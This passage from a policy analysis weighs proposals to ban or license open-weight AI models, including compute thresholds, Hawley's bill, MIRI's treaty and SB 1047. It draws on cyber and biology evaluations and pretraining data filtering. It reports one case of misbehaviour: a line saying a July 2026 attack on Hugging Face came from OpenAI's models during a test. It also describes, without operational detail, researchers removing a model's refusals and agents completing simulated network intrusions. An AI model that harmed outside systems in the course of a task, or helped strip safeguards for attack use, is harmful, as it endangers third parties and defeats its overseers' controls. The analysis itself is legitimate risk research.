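CFG's threshold was a hundred times higher than the Center for AI Safety's, and no open-weight model with publicly known training compute had reached it when the summit met. Llama 3 70B came closest, at roughly two thirds of it. CFG therefore had some grounds for saying that the ban would not impede most research on open models. But in July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion training tokens imply at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A ban agreed in Seoul would have prohibited its publication, but no government had adopted one.

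CFG's recommendations also conflict on how the line should move. In an opening note, CFG describes 10^25 FLOP as the edge of the "unknown frontier" and says that governments should raise the line once models above it turn out to be safe. In the main text, it says they should periodically lower the line, because better algorithms and hardware allow developers to get more out of the same compute. Raising the line would keep the rule aimed at the newest models, whose abilities nobody has tested yet, while lowering it would keep the rule aimed at roughly the same level of ability, which would fall further and further below the frontier. A lagging model would eventually become legal if the line rose. If the line fell, the model could stay banned, or even become banned after years of being legal to train and publish.

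### A ban by country of origin

Senator Hawley introduced his bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, rated R1 on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from September 2024. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Hawley's office called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" and presented the bill as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity.

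The import ban would start 180 days after enactment and has no threshold. On that date it would have covered R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and every smaller Chinese model, down to ones that run on a phone. The text the U.S. Senate published covers much more than language models, because it defines AI to include any automated system that uses computation to make or aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The banned "technology" includes memory chips, hard drives and cloud services made to run AI.

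Gupta and Reddie (2025) pointed out in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that this definition covers practically all software. They found code from Chinese organisations in PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and in vLLM, a common tool for running language models. An American company could therefore break the import ban without using a Chinese model.

The export half of the bill, which would prohibit sending AI technology to China, may matter even more for open weights. Gupta and Reddie argue that if an American researcher published AI code and a Chinese company downloaded it, the download would count as an export. If the same reasoning holds for weights, Meta and other American companies could not have published open-weight models such as Llama without risking a violation, because nobody can keep a public file from Chinese users. Just Security's *Export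 Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also interprets both halves of the bill as covering open models. The Biden administration had just taken the opposite approach, restricting exports of closed models' weights but not open ones. Just Security connects that choice to the backlash against SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that had included open models.

Press coverage focused on the penalties. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* mentioned a $1 million fine for knowingly downloading a Chinese model, in addition to the 20-year maximum prison term. The bill reserves criminal penalties for people who violate it "willfully", which in American criminal law usually means they knew they were breaking the law. Other violations would bring civil penalties. The bill doesn't define importation, so the Commerce Department might have had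 to decide whether a download counts when writing the regulations, which would be due within 90 days. Copies on American computers before the start date would probably not count as imports.

Gupta and Reddie predicted that the bill would not pass without heavy changes, and so far it hasn't advanced. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025), it has one sponsor and no amendments, and no action has been recorded since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The idea of restricting models by country of origin returned in the White House and Commerce Department plans of 2026.

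### A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, to kill everyone. Its draft treaty is the most severe of the five proposals and also the one least concerned with open weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce three limits, which would apply equally to open and closed models:

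- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code and data for inspection and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only training techniques from an approved list.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

To make this enforceable, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The treaty body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

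As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using all of them, partly because many have public weights that nobody could withdraw. Ordinary fine-tuning would also remain legal. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the limit on further training works out to

10^23 / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 2.4 × 10^11

or about 240 billion tokens, far more than most people who adapt a model ever use. Inspectors would get involved from about 24 billion tokens.

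New models would be treated differently. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists two well-known open-weight models above the threshold, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The table compares the three compute thresholds, using MIRI's figures for the DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, Epoch AI's for Grok 4, and the rule of thumb for the rest.

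| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 8.4 × 10^22 | no | no | no |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 1.6 × 10^23 | yes | no | no |
| GPT-3 (closed) | 2020 | 3.2 × 10^23 | yes | no | no |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | yes | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | yes | yes | no |
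| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | yes | yes | no |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | yes | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |

R1 used about a ninth as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so CFG's threshold would have stopped Llama but not R1, even though R1 was better at reasoning and was the model that alarmed Congress. MIRI's threshold would have stopped both, but it would also have stopped models that MIRI's own researchers consider harmless.

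MIRI openly writes that the proposed line is far below today's frontier models, which it believes "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". In an earlier submission to the NTIA, MIRI (2024) judged that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it counted their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. But it argued that developers should publish the weights of future models only if they could be confident that this would cause no significant harm.

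The institute set the compute limit low as a safety margin. It would prefer to limit capability directly, but developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. The compute required for a given level of ability has also been falling by a factor of about three each year, and the institute imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after it wrote the proposal. By then, a 10^24 FLOP training run would achieve what took between 3 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods, which is about the range of R1, gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3 70B. The limit would therefore hold new models roughly at the level of good open-weight models from 2025.

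How convincing this argument is depends almost entirely on the risk you have in mind. If a single training run could lead to human extinction and nobody knows where the danger begins, a wide margin makes sense, and losing some harmless models matters little by comparison. If the worry is that criminals will misuse open-weight models, the argument gives little reason to ban a new model that is no better than the 50 to 100 the treaty leaves in circulation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency between countries.

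### Bans, licences and bans in effect

A licence is effectively a ban if open-weight developers can't meet its conditions. Three of the five proposals go further, and each would ban a different activity outright.

| Proposal | Outright ban | Licence or other conditions | Open-weight models over the line at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2023 | none | licence to develop models above 70% on MMLU, among other triggers | fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, unless exempt |
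| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | none stated | duties that 1a3orn considered impossible for open releases | Llama 2 13B and 70B |
| CFG, 2024 | publishing models of 10^25 FLOP or more | regulation of the same models when closed | none known |
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | importing Chinese AI and exporting AI to China | none | all Chinese models, and possibly American ones through the export clause |
| MIRI, 2025 | training above 10^24 FLOP | approval from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | R1, gpt-oss-120B and dozens more, all still usable |

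The Center for AI Policy's first plan is the hardest to classify. It was announced as a licensing scheme, under which an open-weight developer could in principle have received a licence. But the Center's representative wanted the power to stop open-weight models from improving, and the later "high risk" tier banned open release outright. The Center for AI Safety's proposal looks like a ban in effect, if 1a3orn's reading of its duties is right. The Future Society's proposal is more clearly a ban in effect, because it includes a duty to withdraw a model on demand.

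## How dangerous is a model that is behind the frontier?

A model behind the frontier can be dangerous, but the added danger depends on the type of harm and on what attackers can already use. By late 2026, the best open-weight models could carry out some cyberattacks largely by themselves. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and the largest laboratory trial used closed models from mid-2025.

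### Danger as a fixed level

The basic argument for restricting lagging models is that harm depends on what a model can do, not how it ranks against other models. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the existence of a better model doesn't help the hospital. A model is dangerous once its capability c reaches the danger level D.

Some closed models may already be close to such a level. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks. That doesn't show GLM-5.2 could help with weapons, since the two models may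 differ more in biology or chemistry than in hacking. But if open-weight models keep catching up to closed ones, people will eventually be able to download a model that can do whatever Opus 4.6 can.

Critics can accept this argument and still oppose a ban on today's lagging models, because it doesn't show which of them are dangerous enough to justify one. According to Semafor's July 2026 opinion piece *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, Chinese open-weight models did not yet seem capable of much damage, though later ones could be.

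Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A regulator that demands proof of safety will therefore reject even weak models, while one that demands proof of danger will let some dangerous models through before anyone notices what they can do. Letting a dangerous model through does more harm when its weights are open, because nobody can recall them. This is a good reason to be cautious about a model that beats every earlier open-weight model, but it does little to justify banning one that trails dozens of others.

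### How to work out marginal risk

A simple formula expresses the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = H(B + m) − H(B)

where m is the new model, B is everything attackers can already use, and H is the harm you would expect in each case. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

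1. Identify the threat. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people cause without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against the harm.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, while one that lets beginners do an expert's work may add a lot.
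5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

In one of two examples, Kapoor and colleagues considered software that searches for security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders could use them too. As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

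Kapoor and colleagues also examined sexual images of real people made without consent, and found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. This harm existed before open-weight image models, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 such images of women. But users could fine-tune open-weight models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result. Many of these models were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so a rule aimed at models near the frontier would have missed them.

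They also checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. Those six may still be right, but they could not by themselves show that open-weight models had made society less safe. They acknowledge that the framework leaves out the benefits of a release and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Kimi K3 against three baselines

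The danger from Kimi K3, for example, depends heavily on B. Suppose a criminal gang has got into a small company's network and wants to take it over. Gangs already do this by hand with freely available tools, and many small companies have weak defences. UK AISI and CAISI tested roughly this situation with a simulated 32-step attack, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten runs.

Kimi K3 helps attackers a good deal more than a web search and ordinary hacking tools do, because on average it completed more than half of the steps by itself. A gang without an expert would gain the most, while one with an expert would mainly save time.

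The best argument for restricting lagging models may be that an attacker might find them more useful than stronger closed models. The leading American models are much better at this attack, but their developers filter requests and can close the accounts of suspicious customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work in the tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

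A rough calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose a closed model's safeguards fail with probability p and otherwise stop the whole attack. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten, so an attacker using one of them would succeed with a probability of about 0.65p. Kimi K3 succeeded with a probability of about 0.1. The closed model is the better choice if

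0.65p > 0.1, or p > 0.15

If the attacker cares about partial progress, the comparison is between 28.5 steps and 17, so the closed model is more useful only if p exceeds 17/28.5, or about 0.6. A closed model's safeguards would therefore have to stop between 40% and 85% of attacks, depending on the attacker's goal, before Kimi K3 became more useful. The institutes' tests can't be used to estimate p, because the institutes ran the closed models with the filters off. Ten attempts, with one success, is also a very small sample.

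Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. A company can't easily tell an attacker looking for a security flaw from a programmer trying to fix one, so its filters will let some attacks through. But the company can close an account once it notices the abuse, and attackers who know this may prefer a model they can run without a company keeping records. Better safeguards on closed models therefore make unguarded models behind the frontier more attractive to attackers.

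Kimi K3 added less risk when compared with other open-weight models. It did better on both of the institutes' tests than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but it did not pose a new kind of danger. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build the complete exploits that Kimi K3 had failed to build. Banning only Kimi K3 would have been somewhat useful in July, but by September anyone who wanted to build exploits could have downloaded a better model.

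All of these comparisons depend on results from a simulated network carrying over to real ones. The simulation had no active defenders, so the added risk is probably smaller for a company that monitors its network. Defenders can also use open-weight models.

### Can attackers improve a model after its release?

Tests at release may underestimate how capable a model can become, because anyone with the weights can keep improving it. They can train it further, connect it to better tools or apply methods invented after its release. Anysphere, for example, built its coding model on one from Moonshot AI for a legitimate purpose.

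OpenAI tried to measure this danger before it released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they made one version for biology, which could search the web, and another for hacking.

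The threshold for success was OpenAI's "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's closed model o3 was below that level, but OpenAI had treated its newer ChatGPT Agent as High since July 2025 as a precaution. So gpt-oss was already behind the frontier in biology when it came out.

The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a browser better. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

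The extra training improved the model's hacking much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of that set would take 367 attempts per puzzle. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it received hints. Training on hacking did not help much because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good approach too early.

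According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, and another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated the baseline and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to it.

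OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in this result, but the study's design is stricter than testing only the released version. The study's main weakness is that the researchers could try only the methods available in 2025. They used fairly simple tools and small sets of training examples, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some of what the model could do.

Critics of restriction can also point out that someone who spends a million dollars improving an old open-weight model may end up with something worse than next year's free one. Kimi K3, a new model, completed a whole network attack less than a year after gpt-oss had failed at simpler ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from August 2026, goes further and says that people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. That is too strong, because OpenAI's researchers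 did improve gpt-oss at biology, though they did not turn it into a frontier model even with OpenAI's own methods.

### How small additions accumulate

Marginal risk has a weakness as a basis for rules, because a series of harmless-looking steps can end somewhere dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose a regulator approves any model that exceeds the best existing open-weight model by no more than δ. If the best one starts at capability c₀, then after n releases it can have reached

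c₀ + nδ

and it passes the danger level D after about (D − c₀)/δ releases, even though the regulator approved each one. Take Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.7 points more on Epoch AI's index than GLM-5.1, released thirteen days earlier. A regulator might reasonably call that a small step. Ten steps of that size come to 17 points, about twice the gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models.

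*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. A regulator could do the same by comparing each new model with both the latest release and a fixed reference, such as the open-weight models of a particular year.

This argument applies to the best open-weight model of its day. Most lagging models are weaker than one people can already download, so they add nothing to c₀ + nδ. The exception is a weaker model that is so small or cheap to run that many more people can use it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise, so the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Many more people could use a small model with the same dangerous skill, even if it arrived two years later.

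### Attack and defence in biology

A software company can often fix a security flaw within days of learning about it, but medicine can't respond that quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that this might give attackers a lasting advantage in biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas the defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

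If Amodei is right, a model behind the frontier would be safe only until it became capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could count on fixing the problem afterwards. But he treats this as something to test for before release, and he opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would not stop bioterrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

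*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with no human guidance. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a harmless marker gene. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

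Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The language-model group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that beginners could not easily spot.

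The models may still have helped. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all the tasks. It put the average improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small for what it set out to measure. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% and 40%, but with the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

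The trial used the best models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available for roughly the last two of the eight weeks. This makes the trial less informative about the frontier of late 2026 but more relevant to models that lag behind it. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so participants got roughly the kind of unfiltered help that an open-weight model gives. By April 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. So the trial is decent evidence that an open-weight model of about that level won't give most beginners a virologist's skills, provided that it is no better at biology than its general score suggests. The trial is weak evidence about newer open-weight models, and it doesn't cover people with training.

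Results from computer-based tasks look more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes a study with eight sets of such tasks in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. It also cites work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially ordered DNA. Accurate guidance does not ensure that a beginner will succeed in the laboratory, as Hong and colleagues found. But the physical work may become a smaller obstacle as people get better at using models and laboratories automate more of it.

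Astral Codex Ten argues that small AI-assisted bioterror attacks would come before very large ones, and expects governments to ban open-weight models as soon as an attack kills a few people. Most bioterrorists have been very ineffective, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The best objection, which the post also gives, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack before a very large one.

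A government that waits for the first attack before acting can stop new releases, but it can't withdraw the models that people have already downloaded. Waiting works only if those models are still well short of what a catastrophic attack would need. That seems plausible for biology in 2026, although nobody has shown it for the newest open-weight models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

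Developers could avoid some of this by publishing models that never learned the dangerous material. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the training data. Their filter searches documents for terms such as "pathogen" and can pass suspicious ones to a small AI model for a closer look. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

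The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. The filtered models did much worse on tests of topics related to biological weapons and as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering remained effective through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

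That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were trained on. An attacker who had the right text would still need far less computing power than the original developer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack combining further training with supplied documents.

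Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data doesn't seem to weaken it much at biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as the closed o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

Later research has made filtering more effective. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also trained models to get worse at a subject at intervals during their main training. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. It is unclear whether this would work as well for models hundreds of times larger.

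*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models. These models can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a ranking of general capability would be a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

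Filtering also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions expense, filtering mistakes and damage to the quality of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still considers it the safer option because safeguards added after training are weak. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. It also can't help with models that are already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem.

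### Safety tests and misuse in 2026

Developers often report how many harmful requests their models refuse. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model that the company calls competitive with GLM-5.2. Averaged over conversations and types of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a company that wants to put the model in a product, but they don't measure what the model could do after an attacker had retrained it. OpenAI tested a retrained version of gpt-oss for this reason.

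Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. They want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a single skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. They say Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

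The same framework recommends only light measures, such as simplified testing, for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. This fits badly with its lower danger threshold, because as the frontier rises, a model can fall well below it and still be above the threshold. The recommendation makes sense as a way to save effort while the frontier is only slightly dangerous, but it would become unsafe if the frontier moved far beyond that point. Z.ai publishes lagging models, so it would benefit from light rules for them.

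There is much less evidence of actual misuse than of dangerous capabilities. The clearest cases are still the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. Wallace and colleagues mention reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and exploits, but these reports don't show how much difference open weights made. One of the most prominent AI-related attacks of 2026, the July attack on the model platform Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's models during a test.

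Misuse of open-weight models could be common and still go unreported, because it is hard to trace. A company that sells access can check its records and report abuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a private computer. If a gang used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit, investigators might find the exploit but never learn which model had helped. The lack of known cases is some evidence against very large harms, which would be hard to miss, but only weak evidence against a modest rise in ordinary crime.

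### The NTIA's finding in 2024 and what has changed

The American government last gave a detailed public answer to this question in July 2024, when the NTIA advised monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. The agency assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

Some of the missing evidence now exists, and it has changed the assessment of hacking risk most. Early in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful use of open-weight models to find security flaws automatically. Two years later, government testers watched an open-weight model take over a simulated company network, and the model that replaced it as the best open-weight model at hacking could build complete exploits. In biology, a proper laboratory trial has now found that models give beginners at most a modest benefit, though the models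 it tested are no longer the best available. Researchers have also shown that developers can test a model's worst case before release and make some dangerous knowledge harder to restore.

The NTIA's advice against restrictions therefore still looks right for new models that are no more capable than those of 2024, many of which a broad ban would cover. The government would have to reassess the risk for GLM-5.3 and its successors, and it has no agreed threshold for acting on the result. Zhang notes that the NTIA and AISI both recognise limits on open-weight releases at the frontier as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to impose them.

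## How do bans come to cover more than was intended?

A law aimed at dangerous models can end up restricting harmless ones, even if no drafter intended it. Its threshold may go out of date, it may extend to everything people build from a covered model, and companies unsure of the rules may give up more than the law requires. Lawmakers may pick a criterion that has little to do with danger, such as country of origin, or officials may extend a power they first used on other models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

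### Compute thresholds go out of date

Suppose a legislature draws a line T at the training compute of today's largest model. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will exceed the line by a factor of 100 after

t = ln 100 / ln 5 ≈ 2.86 years

Developers also learn to do more with less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is roughly MIRI's figure, then by that time someone can match the original model with

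T / 3^2.86 ≈ T / 23

The law now restricts models trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute. It also does not cover new models trained with compute between T/23 and T, even though these can be as capable as the model that worried the legislature.

Supporters of a fixed threshold have a good reply to the charge that it comes to cover too much. A model trained with exactly T today is more capable than one trained with T when the threshold was set, because the same compute now achieves more. If the original model was dangerous, the new one probably is too, however far it trails the frontier. So an old threshold covers too much only if the legislature originally set it below the danger level, or if the danger level has risen since, for example because defenders have fixed the flaws that such models could exploit. The marginal risk may also have shrunk because similar models are already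 public. It is harder to defend the threshold's failure to cover models that now reach the original model's capability with less compute, because those are models it was meant to catch.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. This isn't a ban, and developers can try to rebut the presumption, but CFG wanted to ban publication at the same threshold. Epoch AI, in an undated count, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many.

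Both numbers are uncertain. When a developer has published no details, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from benchmark results, so it may overestimate the compute used for an efficient model that scores well. The count also leaves out fine-tuned versions.

The growth of the largest training runs only roughly fits the calculation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. Compute therefore grew 25-fold in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Growth has also been uneven across developers. Like CFG's threshold, the EU's presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not R1, which needed far less compute.

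A fixed compute line would still fail if the largest training runs grew more slowly. At threefold growth a year, the line would take 4.2 years to fall a hundredfold behind the frontier, and by then developers could match the original capability with a hundredth of the compute. Slower growth would delay when the rule starts to cover lagging models, but it would not change how quickly dangerous models fall below the line.

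Compute still has advantages as a trigger. Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy because it is linked to benchmark performance, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. A legislature could also set a formula for adjusting the compute threshold over time. It would then have to choose between raising the threshold as the frontier advances and lowering it as training becomes more efficient, a choice that CFG left unresolved.

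### Derivative models and California's SB 1047

People build many derivative models from each popular open-weight model. By the time the AI Alliance, an industry and research group whose members include Meta and IBM, campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024, people had uploaded more than 600 derivatives of Llama 3 to Hugging Face. A law that covers a base model therefore has to specify who is responsible for its derivatives.

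An early version of SB 1047 applied to models trained with 10^26 FLOP and to others with similar performance. The AI Alliance objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers would have to be able to shut down a covered model and every derivative of it, which is impossible once the weights are public.

The bill exempted models without a "hazardous capability", but the AI Alliance doubted that any model could qualify. Developers had to decide before training whether a model would be exempt, and a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The group concluded that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

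The objection to the shutdown duty was sound. The objection about fine-tuning looks weaker now, because OpenAI did much of what the bill asked when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. But this test required a finished model, so it was still unreasonable for the bill to demand a decision before training. As the AI Alliance acknowledged, no open-weight model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so the bill would not have restricted any that existed.

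Before passing the bill, California's legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives that the developer still controlled. They dropped the exemption procedure and the clause about similar performance, and restricted the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become the developer of a new covered model. For derivatives with less fine-tuning, the original developer would still have to take reasonable care that they did not cause catastrophic harm.

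Very few people would have crossed that line. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it works out to

3 × 10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 1.25 × 10^13

or about 12.5 trillion training tokens, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 in the first place. So the amendments protected students and small companies that fine-tune models, and left the responsibility with whoever had published the weights. That is a sensible division if you want to protect small developers. It could still discourage publication, because a company like Meta would have to think about what any stranger might turn its model into.

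If the law had left out all derivatives, developers could easily have evaded it by slightly altering a covered model and publishing it as a new one. But a rule that covers every derivative regardless of ability would still apply to a model that someone had compressed until it ran on a phone and had lost most of its ability. Regulators can avoid some of this by treating minor changes as part of the original model. Epoch AI reported that EU discussions were moving towards not regulating fine-tuned versions separately, under certain conditions.

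Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly on the grounds that it covered too little. In his veto message, he wrote that a law based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

### Do companies drop models that are still legal?

A company that isn't sure whether a model is legal has to weigh what it earns from it against what it might lose. Suppose a hosting company earns v a year from a model, faces a penalty P if the model turns out to be illegal, and puts the chance of that at q. It will drop the model if

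q × P > v

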